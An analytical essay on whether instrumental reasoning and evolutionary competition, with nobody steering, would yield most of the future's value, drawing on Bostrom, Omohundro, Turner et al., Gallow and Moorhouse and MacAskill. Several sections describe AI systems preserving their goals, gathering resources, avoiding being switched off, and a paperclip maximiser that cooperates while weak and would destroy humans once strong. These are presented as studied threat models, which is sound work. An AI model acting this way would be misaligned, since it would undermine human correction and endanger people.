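# Would instrumental rationality and evolutionary competition alone capture most of the value of the future?

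## The question and the ideas behind it

Instrumental rationality is skill at finding means to an end, whatever the end is. Evolutionary competition is the process by which the agents, habits or aims that spread fastest come to outnumber the rest. Both could matter greatly over the long run, because powerful agents with almost any goal have reason to gather resources, knowledge and security, and rivalry favours those that do it best. Writers on the long-run future disagree about how good the world would be if these two pressures shaped it and nobody steered it towards the good. Such a world might have impressive science, stable cooperation and many contented minds, or it might have the science but nobody for whom it was worth having.

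"Nobody steered" means that no person or institution controls the overall outcome and directs it towards the good. Individual agents in such a world may still have excellent aims and work hard for them.

### An exchange from 2012

A bold version of the optimistic answer appeared in 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a research organisation called the Singularity Institute, and Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, debated whether a superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers worked from an explicit theory of how to make it friendly. That fear was common at the institute, but Goertzel said that nobody had ever given him a proper argument for it.

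In the comments, a user called timtyler went much further than Goertzel, writing that evolution leads to technical, scientific and moral progress, so superintelligent machines will probably be "super-moral". The only pessimistic argument timtyler had seen was that most possible goal-directed agents would be psychopaths. This seemed feeble to timtyler because most possible buildings are piles of rubble, yet the world is full of skyscrapers.

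Another commenter, Carl, tried to clarify timtyler's claim. The original comment seemed to him to imply that the products of instrumental reasoning (science, factories, the settlement of galaxies), together with evolutionary competition, would be "enough to capture most of the potential value of the future". But timtyler might have meant only that the future would more likely than not turn out acceptable, either because humans shaped the machines well or because outside pressures did, a weaker claim that few readers would dispute much.

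Carl agreed that superhuman agents would probably be better than people at keeping bargains, building a reputation for fair dealing and designing institutions, since all of these benefit the agent. Carl's doubt was about "slack", the resources an agent has left to use as it likes after dealing with its allies and rivals, because skill at cooperation does not determine how an agent uses them.

timtyler's reply disowned half of the view. The comment had said nothing about instrumental reasoning, timtyler answered. Instrumental values might well lead machines to preserve some humans for the historical record, but that was a separate position on a separate topic. The claim was about evolution, which had produced the value in the present and would produce the value in the future. Humans were part of that process and no alternative to it. Nor was evolution just competition: it also included symbiosis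 and mutation, and future mutations would increasingly come from intelligent design.

Neither party to the exchange defended the whole thesis, and timtyler's version is much harder to test than Carl's. If evolution includes deliberate design, then people who set out to make the future good, and succeed, also count as part of evolution. Evolution will then produce whatever value there is, almost by definition, and we learn nothing from the claim about what would happen without deliberate design. timtyler's historical evidence has a similar weakness. The end of slavery and the long decline in violence did happen in a competitive world, but many people also campaigned against slavery, and we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement would have come without them.

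The thesis Carl stated is the more useful one to examine, even though the person it was attributed to did not accept it. If it were true, it would not matter much who or what ended up in charge.

### Goals, and how little intelligence settles about them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a person who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants their car keys. If they hear that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate, they no longer have a reason to make the drive or take the keys. Chocolate may itself be a means to pleasure, in which case pleasure is the final goal. An agent can also want the same thing in both ways. Most humans, for example, value their own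 survival for itself and also need it for nearly everything else they hope to do.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued against counting on a sufficiently intelligent agent to work out which final goals are worth having. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine might be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi for ever, or maximise the number of paperclips. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

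The obvious reply from moral philosophy is that if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a superintelligence would become good. Bostrom answered that an agent could be excellent at choosing means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still plan his life, including his Tuesdays, with great skill.

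Goertzel resisted for a different reason. He thought that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal in some sense that current definitions of intelligence miss. He suspected that a highly intelligent system that interacted freely with the world and could revise its own top-level goals would be very unlikely to end up with that goal, though he admitted he had no rigorous argument. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is possible, not what is likely. But as one commenter under the dialogue pointed out, the improbability of one particular arbitrary goal does not make the whole class of unwelcome goals improbable. Optimists need some mechanism that pushes final goals towards good ones, and intelligence alone does not obviously do this.

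### Two pressures that are easy to confuse

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to count grains of sand and one that wants to make paperclips would both achieve more if they survived and had more energy to use. Bostrom claims only that this holds for a wide range of final goals and situations, and he adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice the instrumental reasons that apply to them.

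Selection works differently. It requires variation, meaning that members of a population differ in some trait; inheritance, meaning that their copies, children or imitators tend to have the trait too; and differential spread, meaning that some versions of the trait lead to more copies than others. Given all three, the population changes even if no member understands why or wants it to. For example, early peoples got their food in different ways, children learned their parents' way, and land could feed more people when farmed than when hunted. Farming could therefore spread without anyone preferring a farming world. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists the rise of agriculture among the most important changes in history that no one chose. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition drives in a direction almost nobody would have picked, whether the result is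 good or bad.

Goertzel conflated the two pressures. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Goertzel took this to be an evolutionary argument, which would hold if a population of distinct AIs competed for resources but not if, say, the AIs merged into a loosely joined network of minds. Commenters replied that the argument doesn't need a population. They argued that a single machine that can reason about its goals will conclude that becoming more capable would help it achieve more of them, and that competition would only eliminate machines that had failed to reach this conclusion. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, also separates the two pressures, treating instrumental convergence as a reason to expect power-seeking even in systems that natural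 selection did not shape.

The commenters seem to be right on this point, and Goertzel's mistake matters for the larger question. Instrumental reasoning and selection can lead to the same behaviour, such as hoarding energy, but they affect final goals differently. Instrumental reasoning normally leaves an agent's final goal unchanged, so a sand-counter who builds power stations still wants to count sand. Selection can change which final goals exist in the population. If agents who care about sand spread more slowly than agents who care about having descendants, few sand-counters will be left after enough generations, however cleverly each of them reasoned.

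### Value on purpose and value by accident

Some good things exist because somebody wanted them, or wanted something that they are part of. Others are by-products of things people did for other reasons. An example from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who took up the competition problem in 2025, illustrates the difference, though he used it for another purpose. A parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. Carlsmith separates the labour (the guard's), the values directing the labour (the parent's) and the thing valued (the children). The parent intends the children's safety. Suppose the guard also enjoys the quiet nights and reads a lot of novels. That enjoyment is good too, but it is a by-product. If an alarm system becomes cheaper than the guard, the parent will buy one, and the guard's pleasant evenings will end without anyone intending to end them.

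By-products have some value, and a very large and busy civilisation might produce an enormous number of them. But they are more vulnerable than things pursued for their own sake, because they last only as long as the most efficient way of doing something else happens to include them.

Carlsmith's analysis assumes that, over the long run, good futures need agents who aim at good things and have a decent amount of power, though he says this is not obvious. The question about instrumental rationality and competition is largely a test of this assumption. If a world of agents who count sand or make paperclips would, as a side effect of their work, contain most of the value that any future could contain, then the assumption is false and the winners' aims hardly matter. Alternatively, the assumption could be true, and competition might happen to leave most resources with agents whose final goals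 are good. Either possibility, or a sufficient mixture of both, would be enough for an optimistic answer.

### Two ways for competition to go wrong

Carlsmith also separates two problems that discussions of competition tend to blur. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would. If one person at a seated concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon everyone has sore legs and much the same view as before. They would all prefer that everyone sat down. In such cases nobody wants the bad outcome, but an agreement to avoid it may be very hard to reach and enforce.

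The second problem remains even where nothing is wasted. It starts from the assumption that agents with good aims can copy any rival's strategy for gaining influence, and so have no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he borrows from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption holds, for example, for two bakers on the same street, one who wants money to give her children a good life and one who wants a sports car. They can run identical shops until they spend the profits, so the first baker's better aim doesn't put her at a disadvantage.

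Now suppose the man wants only to own more bakeries, not a sports car. He reinvests all his profit, while the woman reinvests four-fifths of hers and spends the rest on her children. If each business earns ten per cent a year on what it reinvests, his grows at ten per cent and hers at eight. After fifty years his is about two and a half times the size of hers, and after two hundred, if their heirs carry on in the same way, it is about thirty-nine times the size. She cannot steal his strategy without giving up what she wanted the money for. Nor can she propose a truce, as the concertgoers could, because he sees nothing going wrong and has no wish to slow down.

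Whether real competition is more like the concert hall or the second pair of bakers is partly an empirical question. Carlsmith thinks the bakers' kind of problem is harder, and he lists several other handicaps that might come with good aims, such as scruples about lying. Better ways of making and keeping promises would help with negative-sum competition, because everyone involved wants a way out, but they would help much less against a rival who likes competing. The classic answer to that problem is to limit the competition itself, which requires someone with the power to do so.

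## What counts as most of the value

Carl's 2012 thesis concerned most of the potential value of the future, so testing it requires a way to measure value and a threshold for "most". Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, provide both in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They assign 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor and 1 to the best feasible future, which means roughly the best one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. They score other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, a future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction.

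They call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5, which makes it at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. One half is a natural reading of "most", but they don't think it is special, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55. Oddly, a world most of us would call wonderful can score below 0.5 if something vastly better was possible.

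### A simple accounting model

A rough formula helps to show where value could come from in a world that nobody steers. It is a home-made bookkeeping device and not a result from the literature. Let u be the share of all resources left for agents' final goals after competition has taken its part, and let s be the share of those remaining resources held by agents whose final goals are valuable. Let d be the value per unit of resource of instrumental and competitive activity itself, where the best possible use scores 1 and harmful activity scores below 0. The value of the future is then:

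V = u·s + (1 − u)·d

The formula assumes that value is linear in resources, so that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. It also assumes that agents with valuable aims use their share perfectly, and that what all the other agents want is worth nothing.

Suppose competition uses up a tenth of all resources, agents with good aims hold half of the rest, and the by-products of competition are worthless. Then u is 0.9, s is 0.5 and d is 0, so V is 0.45, just short of half. (Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, has imagined an even split of this kind between two civilisations.) If competition instead uses up 95 per cent of resources and its by-products have slight value, so that u is 0.05, d is 0.01 and s is still 0.5, V falls to about 0.03. If competition uses up half of all resources and does some harm, so that u and s are both 0.5 and d is −0.1, V is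 0.20.

In the strongest version of the thesis, it doesn't matter what the winners want. This means s is zero and V is (1 − u)·d, which can exceed one half only if d does. By-products would have to be more than half as good, per unit of resource, as the best thing anyone could make on purpose. This formula leaves out whatever is enjoyed by the minds that an agent making paperclips needs to run its factories. If we count that work at the same rate d, V equals d, so d must still exceed one half.

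### One future, several scores

These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that value is linear in resources. If 1 per cent of all the resources we could ever reach supported lives as good as lives can be, and the other 99 per cent produced nothing good or bad, that future would score 0.01 on a linear view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a future with only 1 per cent of the possible value could still contain the equivalent of 200 million galaxies of excellent lives. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Many people will find this implausible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live happily and freely, without war and with very little animal suffering. On a linear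 view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guarantee of this utopia, because the utopia occupies only one solar system.

One way to avoid this is to say that value has an upper limit. For example, if we measure good things in units of one common-sense utopia, G units could have a value of G/(G + 1). One unit then scores 0.5, nine units score 0.9, and 200 million galaxies of flourishing score negligibly less than 1. On this view, the future that scored 0.01 is nearly perfect, and the other 99 per cent matters little.

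A bounded view also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. We could subtract the bad from the good and then apply the limit, or apply a limit to each and then subtract. Take ten units of good and one of bad. Subtracting first leaves nine units, which score 0.9. Limiting each first gives 0.91 for the good minus 0.5 for the bad, or 0.41, which is less than the 0.83 that five units of good with no bad would score.

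If good and bad things are scored separately, a tiny amount of suffering is enough to spoil a huge civilisation. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series that includes the essay, puts the amount at one part in 10²² of all resources, or about one star system's worth of bad things in a civilisation spread across every star it could reach. That amount takes us halfway to the lower limit on value if the same amount of good things takes us halfway to the upper limit.

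Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, and the strictest give no weight to happiness. On a strict view, the 200 million galaxies of flourishing have no value, and a universe without suffering is the best possible. Unless a civilisation could have helped suffering creatures elsewhere, extinction would achieve that too, and the scale from 0 to 1 would no longer make sense.

The table gives scores for the future just described and for a second one, which differs only in that a millionth of all resources supports suffering as intense as the flourishing is good.

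| View | 1% flourishing, the rest inert | The same, plus a millionth suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bounded, bad subtracted from good first | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Bounded, good and bad scored separately | nearly 1 | about 0 |
| Strictly suffering-focused | no worse than an empty universe | far worse than an empty universe |

The second column of scores matters for a competitive world because competition might well produce suffering as a by-product. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) puts the chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. This is a personal judgement with an argument behind it. Life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more computation, and total suffering would probably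 rise unless very little of that computation involved suffering.

On this account, a paperclip-maker would not be harmless either. It would have reason to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and it would need large numbers of intelligent robots for its mines and factories. Some useful learning algorithms might also resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. The author allows that some such machines would cause less suffering than a human-friendly one. Still, the possible suffering is a reason to take negative values of d seriously, and on a strict suffering-focused view, only the suffering matters.

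So an unsteered future passes the test most easily on a bounded view that subtracts bad from good before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view is unlikely to be right. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, it doesn't make the test easier for humanity to pass. The universe probably contains so many other civilisations that our contribution is a tiny step along the curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over so short a distance. To make the test easier, the ceiling has to apply only to the difference humanity makes. But then the view can rank one option above another even when, for every level of value, the universe is at least as likely to reach it under the second option.

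Subtracting the bad from the good first also makes the total oddly sensitive to small changes. If millions of galaxies of misery were exactly offset by millions of galaxies of joy, the future would score 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to accept, and their objection seems right.

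Someone unsure which view is right could average the views' scores. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, an unbounded view scores common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views score it at 0.8. With equal weights the average is a little over one half, so the utopia just counts as achieving most of the value. But this method assumes that all three views agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively suggest that fairer methods give unbounded views more influence, which makes "most" hard to reach again.

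### How narrow is the target?

In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the even more pessimistic claim that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. His argument relies on imagining minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one.

A mind without our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted our favourite feelings but didn't care whether they were true might keep feeling that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without ever doing either. A mind that lacked only our concern for experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether such a mind is possible. He claimed that some single omissions would be fatal to the future's value,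 but not that all would.

Yudkowsky also considered the reply that boredom evolved because it was useful, so perhaps any mind without it will lose to minds that have it. He answered that the advantage comes from a limited amount of exploration. An efficient agent tries different options until further search is no longer worthwhile, then repeats the best one it has found. The human craving for novelty is just one way evolution got our ancestors to explore. This seems right, and it applies to other traits too, since their functions may survive competition without the parts we valued.

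Yudkowsky's principle was that, in general, valuable things appear because agents who value them act to create them. A contributor to *On the fragility of values* objected that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. This is a fair objection to the principle as stated, and it shows that d need not be zero, but it is much weaker evidence that d could exceed one half. Carbon dioxide production is also as vulnerable as the security guard's pleasant evenings, since a cheaper source of energy would reduce it.

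Our own evolution is weak evidence that another round of unsteered evolution would lead to something we'd approve of. It looks like a better counterexample because it produced human values without anyone steering it towards them, but we are judging the result by those same values. If some other species had evolved to build a civilisation, it would also have concluded that its history had led to creatures who cared about the right things.

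Yudkowsky's argument is limited because his examples involve one mind that controls everything. A competitive world might contain many agents with different goals, some of which might have the full set of human values. If these agents held a tenth of the resources left after competition, s would be 0.1, even if the rest produced nothing of value. So fragility makes it unlikely that an arbitrary agent's goals are valuable, but it doesn't determine how much the agents with valuable goals end up holding.

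*No Easy Eutopia* reaches a milder conclusion with arguments that don't depend on strange minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many futures would be mostly great if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. This is close to a future that nobody steers. They conclude that very few would be mostly great, because many different things have to go right.

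Even in a common-sense utopia, people could make serious moral mistakes. They might own digital minds as we own software, and treat them much worse than they need to. They might build machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, wrongly assuming that only bliss matters, or they might pursue friendship and knowledge when only bliss does matter. They might also settle for a small population without noticing that a large one would have been far better.

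To show how such errors combine, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of separate factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. A single low factor can make the product low even if the others are high. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but one is 0.03, and the product is about 0.02. With five independent factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, which they treat as the best feasible score. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that.

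*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the series, objects that limiting factors to between 0 and 1 rules out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. This is a serious omission. Allowing negative factors would not fix it, because two negative factors would multiply to give a positive value. Harms need a separate term, as they have in the accounting model when d is negative.

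Assuming that the factors are independent, by contrast, lowers the estimate. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about population and happiness. If the five factors always moved together, about 13 per cent of futures would reach half of the best feasible score, compared with 1.5 per cent if they were independent. Nobody knows how closely the real factors are related.

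Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best uses of matter and energy produce far more value per unit than nearly all other uses. They point out that a few people, cities and scientific papers far exceed the rest in wealth, size and citations, and that the best experiences may similarly exceed others. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two in people's memories is not much evidence about what minds very different from ours could feel, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.

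If it is true, the accounting model overestimates value, because it assumes that agents with good aims use their share perfectly. If they achieve only a tenth of what the best use would, the cheap-competition case scores 0.045 instead of 0.45. On a bounded view, they could make up for this by using more resources, but on a linear view the loss is permanent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider why even a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might not value resources linearly in practice. Such a person might aim above all to produce infinite value and try the most promising methods first, so that further resources added less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the target would still be narrow, because a civilisation would have to pursue something very specific and unusual.

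Good futures could still be likely, all things considered. People might come to agree on what is best, or people with different aims might trade so that each gets most of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave these possibilities to another essay, but their argument suggests that a future without such forces would have to be very lucky to be good.

### When the fittest option is not the best

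If only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value, it matters how likely competition is to lead to one of them. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, is pessimistic about this. In *AI Governance* (2020), he starts from the familiar worry that developers in a race will neglect safety if safety slows them down, and argues that the same can happen to any human value that conflicts with competitive performance. He thinks global economic competition may now be wearing away privacy and relative equality, for example. Over the long run, competition could favour countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He calls this value erosion.

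Assadi asks whether value erosion would count as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Even a good future could qualify if it fell far short of what was possible. Assadi accepts that selection and goodness may be related, since evolutionary processes produced much of the world and it contains many good things. But fitness and moral worth are different properties, and it would be strange to assume that they match perfectly. If the match is imperfect, and the best possible future is many times better than a merely good one, an evolutionary future could lose most of the value available. Assadi does not estimate how good such a future would be, and describes conditions under which it might not arrive.

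This argument has two premises, and a small model, again my own, shows how much depends on each. The model has 20,000 possible ways of organising a civilisation, each with a fitness score and a value score. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is r. Competition picks the option with the highest fitness, whatever its value. With 20,000 options, the winner's fitness will be about four standard deviations above average, a number I'll call m.

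The winner's value will on average be r·m standard deviations above the mean. The most valuable option is about m standard deviations above the mean, so competition captures a fraction of about r of the possible gain. If r is 0.7, that is 70 per cent, which is well over half, and the optimists are right. An imperfect correlation is therefore not enough to establish Assadi's conclusion.

Now suppose that value grows exponentially with the value score v, so that an option is worth exp(k·v). With k = 3, each extra standard deviation makes an option about twenty times as good. The winner is typically worth exp(k·r·m) and the best option about exp(k·m). The fraction captured is the first divided by the second:

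exp(−k·m·(1 − r))

With k = 3, m = 4 and r = 0.7, this is exp(−3.6), or about 3 per cent. The correlation and the winner are the same as before, and only the spread of value at the top has changed.

The typical outcome is 3 per cent, but the average over many repetitions would be several times higher because the fittest option is occasionally also one of the best. A closer link between fitness and value, meaning a higher r, would also raise the typical fraction, but r would have to exceed about 0.94 for the fraction to reach one half with these values of k and m. Lowering k to 0.5 while keeping r at 0.7, so that a standard deviation makes an option only about 1.6 times as good, raises the fraction to 55 per cent.

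Nobody has measured r or k for civilisations, and it isn't clear how anyone could. The exponential version also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. But under the model, people who agree about how competition works could still disagree completely about whether it captures most of the value, because they disagree about how much better the best things are than merely good ones. Someone who thinks value has a low ceiling will expect k to be small near the top, and will be much less worried.

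It also suggests that more competition doesn't necessarily help. If competition chose among far more options, so that the winner stood six standard deviations above average, the winner would typically be much better than before. But the best available option would improve even more, so the fraction captured would fall from about 3 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent.

A future can achieve a low fraction of the best possible value and still be very good. When competition captures 3 per cent, the winner is still worth more than four thousand times as much as a middling option. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse similarly warns that scoring futures as fractions of the best can make them sound barren when they are not. He suggests that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

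## What instrumental reasoning produces whatever the final goal

A powerful agent with no rivals might have a final goal that is worth nothing, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Achieving that goal would add no value, so anything good in the agent's world would have to come from the means it uses. How much good there could be would depend on what those means are and how long the agent needs them.

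### The goals most agents share

In 2008 Omohundro listed six "drives" he expected advanced AI systems to have: protecting themselves, improving themselves, gathering and using resources efficiently, being rational, preserving the scoring rule that represents what they want, and not fooling themselves with counterfeit success. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. His own list has five goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

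An agent that wants something in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself. This doesn't apply to an agent whose goal ends today, and a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy. Self-preservation produces things like repairs, backups and defences. In humans it led to medicine and sea walls, which are good mainly because the people they protect have lives worth living, whereas a paperclip maximiser's backups protect only the paperclip project.

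An agent also has reason to keep its final goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed to making staples. Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent might drop part of a complicated goal that takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. It might also adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal and let others verify this, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. Instrumental reasoning would then improve the agent's final goals, but only if the agent needs partners.

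Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that it only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so violates no requirement. This is more convincing for goals that lapse than for goals an agent deliberately rewrites. A machine that wants paperclips still wants them while it decides whether to rewrite its goal, and it can foresee that doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

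Better cognition leads to better plans and, as a by-product, to science, which is probably the optimist's most impressive example. But knowledge takes time, energy and storage. An agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake has no use for information that will never affect its decisions. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

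Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants. But an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because developing it would take too many resources, because the agent has no use for it, or because it could help rebels. Such an agent would also lack one of our main reasons for inventing things, keeping up in arms races. What counts as better also depends on whose goals we have in mind. The mechanical loom lowered the cost of cloth but made handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers may have had good reason to oppose it.

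Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources, because matter and energy can serve almost any goal. An agent that could build a self-replicating spacecraft could gradually settle much of the observable universe by launching just one. Since this would take so few of the agent's initial resources, even small benefits would justify it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use other galaxies to plan better and to defend the planet. As a by-product, the agent would explore the universe and perhaps survey any life its spacecraft found. The argument assumes that the technology requires few resources and that the territory is unclaimed, and Bostrom admits that the reasoning becomes much more complicated if the agent suspects that other superintelligences exist.

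### How far the convergence goes

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) returns to whether convergence depends on natural selection, this time over the step from "useful for many goals" to "many agents will pursue it". That step has a gap unrelated to selection, which the philosopher Gallow illustrates with money in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help most of us, but few of us try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

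One way to make the thesis precise is to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for simple mathematical models called Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each state carries a reward. The agent's actions move it between states, possibly with an element of chance. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and asked which actions would be optimal under most ways of assigning the rewards.

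They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could expect to collect from then on, averaged over many possible reward assignments. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

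The main proofs rely on symmetry. Suppose one path offers a copy of every option on another path, plus some extra ones. For any assignment of rewards that makes the path with fewer options better, swapping the rewards between matching states gives an assignment that makes the path with more options better. So across all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, the path with more options is better at least as often as the other.

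This means that many different goals can give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent cares about its average reward over the very long run and could settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, being switched off is the best outcome for only one goal in ten. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state, and there are thousands of alternatives to it. Most reward assignments therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's real score.

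The theorems apply to optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say the results do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also give a case in which seeking power is a detour. One path leads to a junction with access to three destinations, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The junction gives the agent more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but when rewards are random, the direct path is better two-thirds of the time.

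Gallow gets weaker results by starting from a broader range of desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each complete way the world could go a random score for how much Sia wants it. The scores are independent, with the same average and a symmetrical spread. For any two acts, such as mining the asteroids and leaving them alone, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. In a one-off choice between three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being Sia's favourite.

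Gallow does find three biases. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, because the expected score of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them and so is rarely extreme. Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If it is offered a different prize each day for many days and can take only one, it will probably pass up the first, because that prize is unlikely to be its favourite.

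The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can pick the better of two outcomes. Changing them leads to a third outcome, in which it chooses *a* with different desires. If the scores for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

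None of this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia's desires are random and it commits to a complete plan in advance, it will probably choose roulette.

The two sets of results differ largely because the agents can care about different things. Sia might dislike interrupting its calculation of pi to seize more computers, however many digits it would gain. In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards belong to states, so an agent has less room to object to how it reached one. But Gallow's independent random scores also exclude nearly all the goals that worry Bostrom, because they almost never form the patterns those goals require. A paperclip maximiser, for example, gives the same score to any two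 worlds with the same number of paperclips, and a higher score to any world with more.

I think Gallow has shown that rationality leads an agent to gather resources only if more resources would help achieve its goals. This is reassuring about the danger to humans, but it weakens the hope for valuable by-products, because a superintelligent agent with no use for the stars would not explore them or do the science needed to reach them.

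Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it is to promote a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that neither of the leading kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on fit, can support the dangerous form of convergence.

### A paperclip maximiser from start to finish

Suppose, then, that an agent does have the orderly and unlimited goal of getting as many paperclips as possible. This assumes that it wants real paperclips. A commenter under the second dialogue argued that it is hard to give a machine a goal about the world itself and not just about its own sensors. The commenter imagined a paperclip maximiser that achieved bliss by putting one paperclip in a box of mirrors, which would leave it with no need to go out into the world for more.

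At first the agent is weak and needs electricity, metal and people's cooperation, so it pays its suppliers and keeps its promises. It may develop and sell better alloys and cheaper power. A human who knew nothing about its final goal might think it an excellent company. But Bostrom warns against relying on this good behaviour, since the agent would destroy us as soon as it expected to achieve more that way than by cooperating.

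The agent would probably produce its best by-products while expanding. To turn planets into paperclips, it needs astronomy, chemistry, nuclear physics, reliable computers and spacecraft that can repair themselves over millions of years. It might also study the remains of dead civilisations for useful techniques, and it would know far more than we do.

But a laboratory uses metal that could be made into paperclips, so the agent should keep one only while its research adds more paperclips than that metal would make. Suppose a discovery would increase the yield by one part in a thousand. It would add up to a thousand tonnes of paperclips if a million tonnes of metal were left to convert, but at most a hundred kilograms if only a hundred tonnes were left. So the agent has less reason to do research as its raw material runs out, even if there is still plenty to discover.

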